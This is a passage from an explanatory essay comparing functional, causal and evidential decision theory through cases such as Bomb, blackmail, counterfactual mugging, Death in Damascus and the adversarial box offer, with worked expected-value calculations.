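The difference comes from how the theories handle observations. CDT and EDT agents first update their beliefs on what they see. In the formula that Yudkowsky and Soares give for FDT, an observation only changes which output the agent intervenes on. She now asks what follows if her algorithm returns "one-box" on seeing two full boxes, and everything else keeps the probability it had before she looked. With a 99% accurate Omega, the sums are:

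- One-box on seeing a full box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.
- Two-box on seeing a full box: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

(If the large box is empty, she takes both boxes and gets $1,000 under either policy.)

Yudkowsky and Soares defend one-boxing here with the same arguments about binding oneself in advance and about who ends up richer. They also argue that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold, although information shouldn't make a rational agent expect to do worse. They think the other two arguments get their force from the one about who ends up richer. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, replies that who does better depends on how you measure success. Whether the box they see is full or empty, anyone gets $1,000 more by taking both. FDT agents do better only if you also count how likely they are to find the box full.

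### Bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) describes a case with higher stakes. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will slowly burn to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of the agent, put the bomb in Left if the simulation took Right, and kept Left empty otherwise. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note explaining that she had predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and will never face another prediction.

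The prediction concerns this choice only if the simulated agent also sees the bomb and the note. The predictor therefore simulates the agent seeing both, and leaves them for her only if the simulated agent takes Right.

Let *D* be how bad burning to death is for her, in dollars. Before the prediction, her two policies compare as follows:

| What she would do on seeing a bomb | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong (1 in 10²⁴) | Expected cost |
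|---|---|---|---|
| Take Right | Bomb in Left, she pays $100 | No bomb, she takes Left for free | About $100 |
| Take Left | No bomb, she takes Left for free | Bomb in Left, she burns to death | *D* ÷ 10²⁴ |

Left is the cheaper policy unless *D* exceeds $10²⁶. If she would pay $10 million to avoid this death, the policy of taking Left has an expected cost of far less than a cent. Once she has seen the bomb, Left costs *D* and Right costs $100. CDT and EDT agents then take Right, while an FDT agent takes Left. The FDT agent reasons that if her algorithm returned "Left" on this input, the simulation would have returned it too, and there would almost certainly be no bomb.

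FDT recommends Left only because the predictor's error rate is so small. With *D* at $10 million, Left has the lower expected cost only if the predictor errs less than about once in 100,000 cases. If she erred 1% of the time, Left would cost $100,000 on average and an FDT agent would take Right. The agent would also take Right if she had initially suspected, with probability 1 in 10,000, that a prankster plants bombs regardless of any prediction, since that alone adds $1,000 to the expected cost of Left. MacAskill's description rules out such doubts, but a real person would find it hard to avoid them.

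### Guaranteed Payoffs

MacAskill objects that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of each option's utility should choose the option with the most utility. He argues that nobody needs expected values when nothing is uncertain, so any plausible theory should respect the principle. He answers the objection that nobody is ever completely certain about the world by saying that an agent gives probability 1 to her evidence, and that a similar principle could cover near-certainty.

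Outside Bomb, the principle requires taking both transparent boxes, and it forbids the traveller rescued from the desert to pay her driver once she is in town. The driver can foresee that a traveller who accepts the principle won't pay, and will very probably leave her behind.

A small bet makes the same point without any danger to life. A reliable predictor offers an agent $2 if she calls a fair coin correctly, and she owes $1 if she doesn't. Nobody can force her to pay if she loses, but the predictor pays winners only if it predicts that they would have paid after losing. Once she has lost, she knows for certain what she would get from each option, so under Guaranteed Payoffs she should keep her dollar. The predictor foresees this and never pays her, so the bet is worth nothing to her. Someone who pays when she loses gains an average of 50 cents per bet.

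MacAskill can consistently say that being someone who pays is useful but that paying is irrational. But then he can't judge FDT by the principle as if both sides accepted it, because it rules out the kind of payment that FDT's defenders recommend.

FDT's defenders also have to show that an FDT agent doesn't ignore what she learns. The researcher Abram Demski, who commented on MacAskill's draft, suggested that FDT does best when judged by the probabilities an agent has before she observes anything. MacAskill replied with an agent who used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches but has since learned that she prefers hummus. By her old probabilities, he argued, she should order avocado. Demski answered in the comments on MacAskill's critique that the old probabilities apply to whole policies, and "order whichever I turn out to like" beats "order avocado whatever I learn". Judging policies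 in advance and updating on the evidence usually lead to the same act. They lead to different acts when somebody has acted on a prediction of what the agent would do if she observed something else.

### How often anyone sees the bomb

FDT's defenders reply that an agent who would take Left almost never sees a bomb. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* quotes a comparison with laughing at the passengers of a crashed plane for having boarded it. Boarding was sensible given what the passengers knew, and out of a trillion trillion agents who take Left, only about one would die.

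The comparison is not quite right, because the passengers didn't know their plane would crash, whereas the agent sees the bomb before she takes a box. She is more like a gambler who has lost a good bet and must decide whether to pay. Bentham's Bulldog thinks rarity is irrelevant, since a theory of rational choice should get rare cases right too.

Schwarz would compare theories across a wide range of decision problems, however the agents came to face them. By that measure, selfish CDT agents generally do better than selfish FDT agents, though he admits he can't prove this is the right measure. Demski would count only problems with a "construction", a specified way of putting agents into them, and would judge agents by how they do in every situation the construction can produce. MacAskill's story has a construction, since it includes a predictor with a stated error rate. If he had said only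 that Left kills and Right costs $100, FDT would have recommended Right.

I think the rarity of these deaths matters, but for a narrower reason than the defenders give. FDT recommends Left only when the expected cost of burning is below about $100, so a critic can't make the deaths common without changing FDT's advice. But this is a point about the policy, and it doesn't help the one agent who has found a bomb.

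### Whether she could be the simulation

Another defence is that an agent who sees the bomb can't be sure she is the real one. If she is the predictor's simulation, choosing Left saves the real agent $100 without burning anyone.

One commenter on MacAskill's critique pointed out that he doesn't specify whether the simulated agent sees a bomb. If she sees none, she takes Left, and the prediction depends only on what the agent does when she sees no bomb. If the real agent then sees a bomb, the predictor must have made one of its rare mistakes. She can take Right without changing the prediction, and UDT also recommends Right. The theories disagree only if the simulated agent sees a bomb too.

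The commenter noted that in that case a selfish agent still has a reason to take Right. If she is the simulation, she will stop existing as soon as she chooses, so the choice doesn't matter to her. If she is real, Left kills her. UDT can't allow for this kind of selfishness, because it ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". Another commenter replied that even a selfish agent would want to bind herself to Left before opening her eyes. The first commenter agreed, but saw no answer to an agent who says she never did so.

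Bentham's Bulldog makes the same point about selfishness and adds that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, in which case the agent knows she is real because she is conscious. This second point is less decisive, because an accurate model of her reasoning will also output "I am conscious, so I am real" and make the same choice. The two outputs stay linked even though she is certain she is real, and FDT requires only that link.

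Uncertainty about being the simulation also doesn't give a CDT agent a clear reason to take Left, even if she cares about the real agent's $100, because CDT favours whichever box she already expects to take. If she expects to take Right, both the simulated and the real agent will see a bomb. She might then give herself an even chance of being real, which makes Left far too dangerous. If she expects to take Left, the real agent will hardly ever see a bomb, so she is almost certainly the simulation and Left is best.

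Some defenders go further and deny that the scene has to be real. In the comments on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, one argued that an algorithm returns an output for an observation whether or not anyone ever makes that observation, so seeing something happen doesn't prove that it is happening. A sceptic replied that whatever is happening to an agent is real by definition. Schwarz, responding to a similar argument about blackmail, said he was sure he was the real version of himself and that nothing he did could make him merely hypothetical.

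### The sleepers

Bentham's Bulldog describes a case in which FDT can't be defended on the grounds that the situation is rare. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor simulates each sleeper and wakes her only if it predicts that, thirty years after waking, she will painfully cut off her own leg for no benefit. The predictor is right 99.9% of the time, and waking is very good for the sleeper.

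Let *W* be the value of waking and *L* be how bad it is to lose the leg. An agent who would cut off her leg expects 0.999 × (*W* − *L*), while one who wouldn't expects 0.001 × *W*. Under FDT, she should therefore cut it off unless losing it is nearly as bad as never waking. Bentham's Bulldog finds this crazy, because she is already awake and cutting off her leg can't make that more certain.

Almost no FDT agent has to burn in Bomb, but in this case 99.9% of them wake up and lose a leg. The case has the same structure as the desert rescue, except that the agent gives up a leg instead of money. Anyone who thinks a selfish traveller should pay her driver purely because people who pay get rescued has to explain why the sleeper shouldn't give up her leg too. Someone who would pay out of gratitude or to keep a promise doesn't have this problem, because the sleeper doesn't owe her leg to anyone.

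Schwarz describes a related case without a predictor. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born. He would rather exist miserably than not exist, so FDT recommends having children. A CDT agent in his position stays childless and has a much better life.

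### Blackmail and ransomware

Blackmail has the same structure as Bomb. In Schwarz's example, someone has committed an indiscretion that would ruin her if it came out, and a blackmailer wants a single payment of $1 to keep quiet. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and the victim will never be in such a situation again. Schwarz says she should obviously pay. Under FDT, she should refuse, because people who would refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this reason is irrelevant to someone already being blackmailed, but concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

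Here too, FDT's advice depends on the blackmailer's accuracy and the size of the demand. Suppose the blackmailer demands $1, ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and he threatens payers with probability *p* and refusers with probability 1 − *p*. A policy of paying costs *p* × $1 on average, and a policy of refusing costs (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000. Refusing is cheaper only if the blackmailer errs less than about once in a million cases. An FDT agent would pay $1 to a blackmailer who was 99% accurate, but would refuse to pay the same blackmailer $100,000.

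In 2026 one defender of FDT read Bomb as a ransomware attack. An extortionist encrypts a company's data, and the company can either pay $100 to recover it or refuse and take a large loss. A refusal also hurts the extortionist, who has wasted a hack and attracted the police, so the extortionist attacks only companies that seem likely to pay. Extortionists almost always leave a company that never pays alone, but occasionally one predicts wrongly and the company loses its data. On this reading, burning to death is a rare bad outcome of a policy that nearly always works, as often happens in game theory.

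The comparison makes FDT's advice look less strange, but it also brings in ordinary reasons for refusing. A real company that refuses may discourage later attackers, and even a CDT agent would count that in favour of refusing. MacAskill removed all such reasons by making his agent the last person in the universe.

Schwarz adds that resisting blackmail doesn't require a new decision theory. A CDT agent who is proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will also refuse, and blackmailers who know this will leave her alone.

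A CDT agent could also commit herself to refusing before anyone makes a prediction. Soares uses a case called retrocausal blackmail to argue that this isn't enough. A researcher obtains the source code of a wealthy AI system and considers releasing a virus that would cost each of them $150 million. The system can stop the virus by paying the researcher $100 million, and the researcher will release it only if confident that the system will pay. The system gets a chance to rewrite itself after the researcher has the code but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus.

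A CDT system won't rewrite itself to refuse payment. The researcher predicts its behaviour from the old code, so a rewrite can't change the prediction, and refusing would cost $150 million instead of $100 million. The researcher foresees that the system will pay and releases the virus. An FDT system refuses to pay, with or without a rewrite, so the researcher has no reason to release the virus.

### XOR blackmail

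FDT's refusal to update on what it sees can also protect an agent from a trick that works on EDT. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, describe a homeowner who hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and drafts a letter asking for $1,000. The letter explains that the predictor sends it only if exactly one of two things is true: she has no termites and will pay on receiving it, or she has termites and won't pay. ("XOR" is the logician's term for "exactly one of the two".)

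With a perfect predictor, there are four possible worlds:

| | She would pay on receiving the letter | She would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Termites | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000,000 |
| No termites | Letter, loses $1,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

An EDT agent who has received the letter considers only the two possible worlds in which she receives it. If she pays, she has no termites and loses $1,000. If she refuses, she has termites and loses $1,000,000, so she pays. A CDT agent refuses, because paying doesn't affect whether she has termites.

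An FDT agent refuses too. Let *t* be the probability, before any letter arrives, that she has termites. A policy of paying costs *t* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *t*) × $1,000 on average, and a policy of refusing costs *t* × $1,000,000. Her policy affects when she gets a letter but not her chance of having termites, so she would be paying $1,000 just to have letters arrive when the house is sound.

The predictor doesn't need to be perfect. If it is 99% accurate and the chance of termites is 1%, an EDT agent who receives the letter expects to lose about $1,100 if she pays and $500,000 if she refuses.

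In Soares's exchange on the MIRI website, an anonymous correspondent accepted that never paying is the best strategy at the outset, but thought that someone who already has the letter should pay, since with a perfect predictor paying guarantees that she has no termites. Soares replied that whatever she has learned, paying has no effect on the termites and so wastes $1,000.

### Making bad outcomes inconsistent

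Soares uses the letter to explain his view that an agent's power to choose is a power to make bad outcomes inconsistent with how she decides, or at least very unlikely. A deterministic algorithm returns only one output on a given input, so every other "possible" choice contradicts a full description of the algorithm. Programmers rely on this when they write a program that compares actions and returns the best one, since returning a worse one would contradict how the program works.

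Suppose a homeowner has no termites and would refuse to pay. To decide whether to send the letter, the predictor has to imagine her receiving it. Her refusal would contradict what the letter says, so the predictor can't honestly send it. Soares writes that "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked, which is sufficient". The homeowner never actually produces a contradiction, but the predictor withholds the letter because she would.

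This is a good account of cases with a perfect predictor. If the predictor in Bomb never erred, nobody who would take Left could find a bomb there, so the scene MacAskill describes couldn't happen to an FDT agent. It can happen because the predictor has an error rate of 1 in 10²⁴. For an agent who really is facing the bomb, taking Left causes the bad outcome rather than ruling it out.

### Counterfactual mugging

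In counterfactual mugging, an agent can face the unpleasant situation even if the predictor is perfect. Omega tells her that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, provided it predicted that she would pay after tails. Omega is completely trustworthy and will never come back.

Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, compared with $0 for refusing. After tails, paying costs $100 and gains nothing, so CDT and EDT agents refuse. UDT agents pay, as do FDT agents that choose by policy.

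Agents who would pay end up in the losing situation half the time, so nobody can dismiss it as rare. They also can't prevent it, because the coin doesn't depend on what they would do. The original version stipulates that the coin was bound to land tails, so the agent can't take comfort in another version of her having received the $10,000, and she would be paying only for the sake of something that didn't happen.

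One objection to paying Omega is that there could be a rival, No-mega, that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Some defenders of paying reply that No-mega is far-fetched once Omega has turned up. But an agent who judges policies in advance can't use Omega's arrival to discount No-mega. If her initial probabilities of meeting Omega and No-mega are *m* and *n*, paying is the better policy only when 4,950*m* > 10,000*n*, which requires Omega to be more than about twice as likely as No-mega.

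A variant called the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma gives a stronger reason to pay. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid had the coin landed the other way. Agents who always pay make $9,900 either way, and agents who never pay make nothing, so those who pay do better in the world they actually live in. A CDT agent still refuses, because paying has no effect on Omega's prediction about the other outcome.

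Readers of the original case soon proposed versions in which Omega asks for something worse after the coin lands tails. In one, Omega would have revealed how to build a safe superintelligent AI if the coin had landed heads, and it now asks the agent to murder fifteen people. In another, heads would have led Omega to fill ten regions the size of the observable universe with happy lives, and tails leads it to ask the agent to destroy the observable universe she lives in.

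By the same arithmetic, if the gift after heads would have saved 1,000 lives, a policy of murdering fifteen people after tails saves 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 15 = 492.5 lives on average. Yet the agent knows the coin landed tails and that the murders will save nobody. This is harder to accept than the gun case, where an FDT agent could at least say that thirty real children were alive because of what her algorithm outputs.

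### Acts and policies

One way to end the dispute is to build on Bentham's Bulldog's distinction between good dispositions and rational acts. CDT would then be a theory of which act is best in the agent's actual situation, and FDT a theory of which policy is best across all the situations she might have been in, so the two needn't conflict.

MacAskill defends a version of this called Global CDT. It applies CDT to everything we might evaluate, including acts, rules and characters. The right act, rule or character is the one whose effects have the highest expected value. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can therefore be the right act even though being a cooperative person is the right way to be. He compares this with chess, where checkmate decides the winner, but a player does better by following rules of thumb such as not bringing the queen out too early.

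The distinction also helps answer an argument from Yudkowsky and Soares, who say that everyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because FDT agents get more of what they want. MacAskill replies that the parent's preference depends on what the parent knows. If he didn't know what was in his daughter's opaque boxes, he would hope that she followed EDT or FDT. If he knew and she didn't, he would hope that she followed CDT and took both boxes.

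Demski objects that separating the levels doesn't refute the argument for FDT, because the best decision procedure should follow the best policy, and the best policy should consist of the best acts. CDT and EDT don't meet this standard, since agents who follow them would often choose to follow FDT in later problems, whereas an FDT agent would choose to keep FDT.

A further practical difficulty is that an agent can't be reliably disposed to take Left and then take Right, since taking Right would show that she wasn't reliably disposed to take Left. MacAskill can accept this, because he evaluates her character and her act separately and doesn't promise that she can have the best of both. But someone who asks him what to do gets two answers and can follow only one.

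Global CDT doesn't reproduce all of FDT's recommendations about policies either. It evaluates a disposition by its effects, and a disposition that an agent adopts today can't affect a prediction based on yesterday's copy of her code. In retrocausal blackmail, Global CDT therefore gives the system no reason to adopt a disposition to refuse, while FDT recommends refusing.

A proposal from 2026 keeps more of FDT's advice by treating it as a theory of commitment. On this view, an agent should now commit permanently to doing whatever it would have been good to have bound herself to do. If she later finds a bomb in Left, she takes Left out of loyalty to her earlier self, and the act need not be rational. Many causal decision theorists could accept this for predictions not yet made. But the proposal gives someone who never made the commitment no reason to take Left, whereas under FDT she should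 still take it.

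## Predictors that penalise whatever the agent chooses

In the orphanage case, Omega penalises only one output, so an agent can avoid the penalty by being someone who leaves the bill. Other predictors penalise whichever option they foresee, so no choice they can predict avoids the penalty. CDT struggles to recommend any choice in these cases.

### Death in Damascus

The standard example is an old story that Gibbard and Harper brought into decision theory. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

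Levinstein and Soares give this problem definite payoffs. The agent values her life at $1,000, and travelling to Aleppo costs $1. Death, who predicts her perfectly, decided yesterday where to go and can't change his plans. She dies if they are in the same city.

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| She stays in Damascus | $0 | $1,000 |
| She flees to Aleppo | $999 | −$1 |

Let *d* be her credence that Death will be in Damascus. Her choice doesn't influence where he goes, so a CDT agent uses the same *d* for both options:

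- Stay: (1 − *d*) × $1,000.
- Flee: *d* × $999 − (1 − *d*) × $1 = *d* × $1,000 − $1.

Since Death is a perfect predictor, *d* should equal her credence that she will stay. If she is certain she will stay, staying is worth $0 and fleeing $999, so CDT recommends fleeing. If she is certain she will flee, fleeing is worth −$1 and staying $1,000, so CDT recommends staying.

Death's predictions don't have to be perfect for this to happen. An agent who is certain she will stay prefers to flee whenever Death's probability *p* of being right, wherever she goes, exceeds 0.5005. This is the same threshold as in Newcomb's problem, because the trip again costs a thousandth of what is at stake. But Newcomb's problem is stable for a CDT agent, because two-boxing looks better whatever she believes about the prediction.

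### Deliberating to an equilibrium

Yudkowsky and Soares describe four ways for a CDT agent to get out of this loop. She could go on believing that she will stay even as she rides to Aleppo. She could keep revising her beliefs until Death arrives, or give up after some number of rounds and do whatever CDT then recommends. Or she could look for a state of uncertainty in which neither option looks better, as the philosophers James Joyce and Frank Arntzenius propose.

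Joyce and Arntzenius build on a model of deliberation by Skyrms. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, explains that in this model the agent's probability of choosing an act rises or falls in proportion to how much better or worse it looks than the alternative. As that probability changes, so do her beliefs about Death, and she recalculates. With Levinstein and Soares's payoffs, her calculations at different stages look like this:

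| Credence that she will stay | Value of staying | Value of fleeing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $999 |
| 0.9 | $100 | $899 |
| 0.7 | $300 | $699 |
| 0.5005 | $499.50 | $499.50 |
| 0.3 | $700 | $299 |
| 0 | $1,000 | −$1 |

Suppose she starts out 90% confident that she will stay. Fleeing then looks far better, but she shouldn't simply leave, because she regards herself as someone who does what looks best. She is therefore more likely to flee than she thought, and Death is more likely to be in Aleppo. If she adjusts her confidence gradually, she ends up 50.05% confident of staying and 49.95% of fleeing. At that point the two options look equally good, and further reflection changes nothing.

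It is reasonable to ask this of her, because her first calculation used beliefs she knew were out of date and she had nothing to lose by correcting them. But reaching an equilibrium in her beliefs doesn't settle where she should go. Joyce says she may go to either city, while Arntzenius thinks CDT determines only what she should believe at the end of deliberation. If she can toss a mental coin, she will want one that keeps her in Damascus 50.05% of the time. If the coin kept her there 60% of the time, fleeing would look better and she would no longer want to follow the coin. Death can also predict how the coin lands, so she dies in either city.

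Khan considers a version in which survival is worth 10, the trip costs 1 and Death is right 99% of the time. Khan gives the equilibrium probability of fleeing as 0.474, which looks like a slip, since the paper's payoffs make it about 0.449. A modern form of the tickle defence brings EDT into line with CDT in Newcomb's problem, but to do the same here it needs further assumptions that Khan finds questionable.

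Arbital's *Death in Damascus* points out that at the equilibrium every mixture of staying and fleeing looks equally good, so CDT needs an extra rule to make the agent adopt the mixture that keeps her beliefs stable. It also points out that once she notices she is on the road to Aleppo, she has a reason to turn back.

She also bets badly. Suppose travel is free and, as part of the same choice, she can pay $1 for a ticket that pays $11 if she survives. At the equilibrium she acts as though her chance of survival were 50%, so the ticket seems worth $4.50 more than it costs, and she buys it. Once she has chosen a city, she knows the ticket is worthless and would sell it back for a cent.

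### Why an FDT agent stays

An FDT agent treats Death's location as depending on her algorithm's output. If the output is "stay", Death is in Damascus and she gets $0. If it is "flee", he is in Aleppo and she gets −$1. She dies either way, so she stays to avoid losing the dollar. An EDT agent also stays, because each choice is conclusive evidence of where Death will be.

Making Death less accurate doesn't change this if he predicts people who stay and people who flee equally well, since her chance of survival is then the same in both cities. But if he were right about 99% of those who stay and only 98% of those who flee, staying would be worth $10 and fleeing $19, so an FDT agent would flee.

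If she chooses by policy, she also has to ask why Death warned her. He can't warn everyone who is about to die, because a warning would send some of them to a city where nothing would kill them. Arbital considers two rules he might follow. Under both, he warns only people who will die if warned. If he says nothing to the others but lets them die anyway, she should stay in Damascus. If he spares everyone he can't truthfully warn, her best policy is to respond to a warning by hiding in the safest place she can find, perhaps near the emergency room of a good hospital. She still expects to die there, but people with this policy get warnings from Death less often.

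### Whether the problem is consistent

In Soares's exchange on the MIRI website, the anonymous correspondent objected that Death in Damascus contradicts itself if the agent follows CDT. Game theorists normally assume that a rational agent has correct beliefs, including beliefs about what she will do, and makes the best response to them. But if she correctly believes that she will stay, her best response is to flee. So she must have a false belief about herself, fail to make the best response to her beliefs, or sometimes escape Death. The correspondent thought it didn't matter what CDT recommends in a problem that can't arise.

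Soares replied that "best response" here means the best response as CDT calculates it. If the agent instead imagines Death's prediction changing with her choice, she can correctly believe that she will stay, and staying is the best response to that belief. All the usual assumptions then hold. Soares counted it in FDT's favour that its followers can satisfy these assumptions in more problems.

He also granted that a machine built to follow the CDT formula exactly would crash or loop. The correspondent felt that a CDT agent ought to notice that she can't escape and choose on some other basis. But CDT requires her to evaluate each city as though Death might be in the other one, so Soares saw this intuition as an argument for FDT. He accepted that every deterministic agent has to imagine impossible things, but he thought CDT has her imagine the wrong ones.

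Joyce's version of CDT weakens the correspondent's objection. An agent at the equilibrium isn't certain where she will go, but her probabilities can be accurate. Both options look equally good, so neither is a bad response by CDT's standards. But she is certain she will die and yet values each option at $499.50, which remains odd.

### A coin that Death can't predict

So far a CDT agent loses about 50 cents on average by sometimes paying for a pointless trip, which is probably tolerable. Random Coin, a case that Levinstein and Soares take from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, is more serious. Travel is now free, and a man called Rhinehart offers to sell the agent a truly random coin for $1. Death can predict whether she will buy it but not how it will land. She has a 50% chance of survival if she buys the coin and uses it to choose where to go, and otherwise she is certain to die.

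An FDT agent values buying the coin at 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499 and not buying it at $0, so she buys it. She would pay up to $500 for it. A CDT agent also values buying the coin at $499, since it gives her an even chance of avoiding Death wherever he is. But whatever her credence about his location, she thinks at least one city is at least 50% likely to be safe. Going there without the coin therefore seems to be worth at least $500, so she declines the coin and dies.

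In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, her life is worth $1,000,000 to her, and she still won't pay $1 for the coin. She is right that buying it wouldn't change where Death will be, but she also knows that people who buy coins survive half the time and everyone else dies.

The coin is useful only if Death doesn't respond to her buying it. Suppose he arranges for something fatal to happen in both cities if he predicts that she will randomise. Buying the coin then wastes a dollar, so an FDT agent stays where she is.

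Levinstein and Soares allow that some other version of CDT might buy the coin, so they add a case called Death on Olympus. Going to Aleppo or staying in Damascus is worth $0 if Death is in that city and $1,000 otherwise. The agent can also pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus, where dying would let her talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her. The climb is therefore worth $500 if Death is there and −$1 if he isn't. Wherever Death is, either city is worth more than the climb, so every standard version of CDT rejects the climb. The CDT agent dies with nothing, while an FDT agent climbs and gets $500.

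A committed two-boxer may not be very troubled by Olympus, since she already rejects one-boxing for the same reason. Random Coin is a harder case for her because that reason doesn't rule out buying the coin. For example, if she stays and Death is in Damascus, she would have done better to buy it.

### The adversarial offer

A CDT agent who leaves Newcomb's problem with $1,000 can say that she never had a chance to get the million. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case in which she loses money although she could have kept what she had. A seller offers the agent two boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each, and she may buy at most one. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that the seller predicted the buyer would not buy, and both believe that these predictions are right 75% of the time. The buyer cares only about her average winnings and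 cannot randomise in a way that the seller can't predict.

Whichever box the buyer takes, it contains money only if the seller failed to predict that she would take it. Her expected gain is therefore

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

EDT and FDT agents buy nothing and keep their money, but a CDT agent buys a box. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be her credences that the seller predicted she would buy B1 or B2, and *p*₀ her credence that the seller predicted she would buy neither. These sum to 1. B1 contains money unless the seller predicted she would buy B1, and likewise for B2, so:

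- Probability that B1 contains $3: *p*₀ + *p*₂.
- Probability that B2 contains $3: *p*₀ + *p*₁.

Together these come to 1 + *p*₀, which is at least 1, so at least one of them must be at least ½. By CDT's calculation, buying that box is worth at least

½ × $3 − $1 = +$0.50.

Once she has paid, she agrees with the seller that her box is probably empty, and she wishes she had bought the other one. Joyce's and Arntzenius's procedure doesn't stop her from buying, because at an equilibrium between the boxes each still looks 50 cents better than buying nothing. Buying nothing never looks best to her, whatever she believes. Even if she were sure she would decline, she would think both boxes were probably full.

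The seller can profit even if her predictions are only slightly better than a coin toss. If she is right with probability ½ + ε, she can replace the $3 with any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). At 55% accuracy, for example, she could use $2.10. A CDT agent would then expect to gain at least 5 cents but would lose 5.5 cents on average.

Anyone who can predict CDT agents has a reason to make them this offer, whereas nobody has much reason to set up Newcomb's problem, which requires giving away a million dollars. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare the offer to rock-paper-scissors, in which most people's moves follow patterns that an opponent can exploit. By October 2020, one online program had played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost.

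### When the buyer can toss a coin

If the buyer can toss a coin that the seller can't predict, she can make money. Suppose the seller predicted that she would buy B1 and so filled only B2. If she tosses the coin to choose a box, she gets the $3 half the time and gains 50 cents on average. But CDT never requires her to toss the coin. It gives her no reason to do so when one box looks better, and when the boxes look equally good it lets her choose by a predictable rule, such as alphabetical order.

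In the ten-box problem aimed at TDT, the predictor responds to the agent's odds of choosing each box. The seller here can instead penalise randomising itself, for example by leaving both boxes empty if she predicts that the buyer will toss a coin. A CDT buyer who expects to toss a coin then thinks the boxes are empty and prefers to buy nothing. But if she is sure she will buy nothing, she thinks the boxes are full and wants to buy one. No option, including randomising, looks best to her once she is sure she will choose it.

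A seller can do better if she can see whether the buyer tosses a coin. She fills the boxes as usual but empties them if the buyer randomises. Tossing a coin now causes the buyer to lose her dollar, so a CDT agent won't do it. The buyer therefore faces the original offer again, takes whichever box looks better, and loses 25 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that detecting whether someone is randomising is no less realistic than predicting what she will choose.

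### From an average loss to a certain one

A lucky buyer in the adversarial offer leaves $2 richer, and CDT and EDT disagree about how to calculate expected value. A certain loss would therefore be harder to explain away. A Dutch book is a set of deals that guarantees someone a loss even though she accepts each deal willingly.

A buyer who can undo her purchase for a small fee may never buy a box if she foresees that she will want to undo it. Oesterheld and Conitzer instead add an earlier choice. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that she will cancel Tuesday's offer for $0.20. The buyer knows all this and can't bind herself on Monday to refuse the boxes on Tuesday.

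A CDT agent would lose nothing by refusing both offers. But she knows on Monday that she will buy a box on Tuesday if she can. On Monday she treats that purchase as something to predict, as an outside observer would, so she expects to lose an average of $0.25 on it. She therefore pays $0.20 to avoid it, which is a certain loss.

An agent who followed EDT on Monday would also pay if she knew that she would follow CDT on Tuesday. So the fault is in the choice she will make on Tuesday by following CDT, and paying on Monday is a sensible response to it.

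Causal decision theorists already accept some inconsistency over time. For example, they stop favouring one-boxing once Newcomb's predictor has acted, because they can no longer influence the boxes. EDT agents also change their minds about transparent boxes once they have looked inside. But here the seller made her prediction on Sunday, and nothing relevant happens between Monday and Tuesday. The buyer's view changes only because CDT treats the choice she is making now differently from the choices she will make later.

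She could avoid the certain loss by following the plan she would have wanted to commit to before her first choice. Buying nothing on either day is better than paying on Monday, so she would refuse the Monday offer. However, this rule doesn't help with the original offer, which involves only one choice. It also makes her answer depend on irrelevant events. If, the day before Newcomb's predictor examined her, she had decided whether to eat a peppermint, the rule would require her to one-box, because committing then would have influenced the prediction.

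### The Psychopath Button

Even without a predictor, an act can be evidence that it will turn out badly. In the philosopher Andy Egan's Psychopath Button case, an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would prefer a world without them, but she would much rather live with them than die. She is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button.

Suppose pressing is worth 1 to her if she isn't a psychopath and −100 if she is, and not pressing is worth 0. Her credence that she is a psychopath is 0.1%, but it would rise to 95% if she learned that she was going to press. By CDT's first calculation, pressing is worth 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 100 = 0.899, so she should press. But given that she presses, her expected payoff is 0.05 × 1 − 0.95 × 100 = −94.95.

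Schwarz explains that this problem is also unstable. Once she decided to press, she would think that she was probably a psychopath, and not pressing would look better. If she decided not to press, she would remain confident that she wasn't one, and pressing would look better. He discusses the view that she ought to end up undecided. On this view, the main purpose of decision theory is to recommend a state of decision or indecision rather than an act.

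An undecided agent still isn't very likely to press. With these numbers, the two options look equally good to her when her credence that she is a psychopath is about 1%, which happens when she is about 0.9% likely to press. Levinstein and Soares accept that Joyce's version of CDT comes close to the right answer here, but they object that she may still press the button occasionally.

FDT's recommendation depends on what a psychopath is. Levinstein and Soares suggest that whether you are one depends partly on what you would choose in various circumstances. The agent's algorithm then helps determine whether she is a psychopath, and she doesn't press the button because she would be one if she did. But if psychopathy were a brain condition that sometimes bypassed her reasoning, her algorithm's output would not help determine whether she had it.

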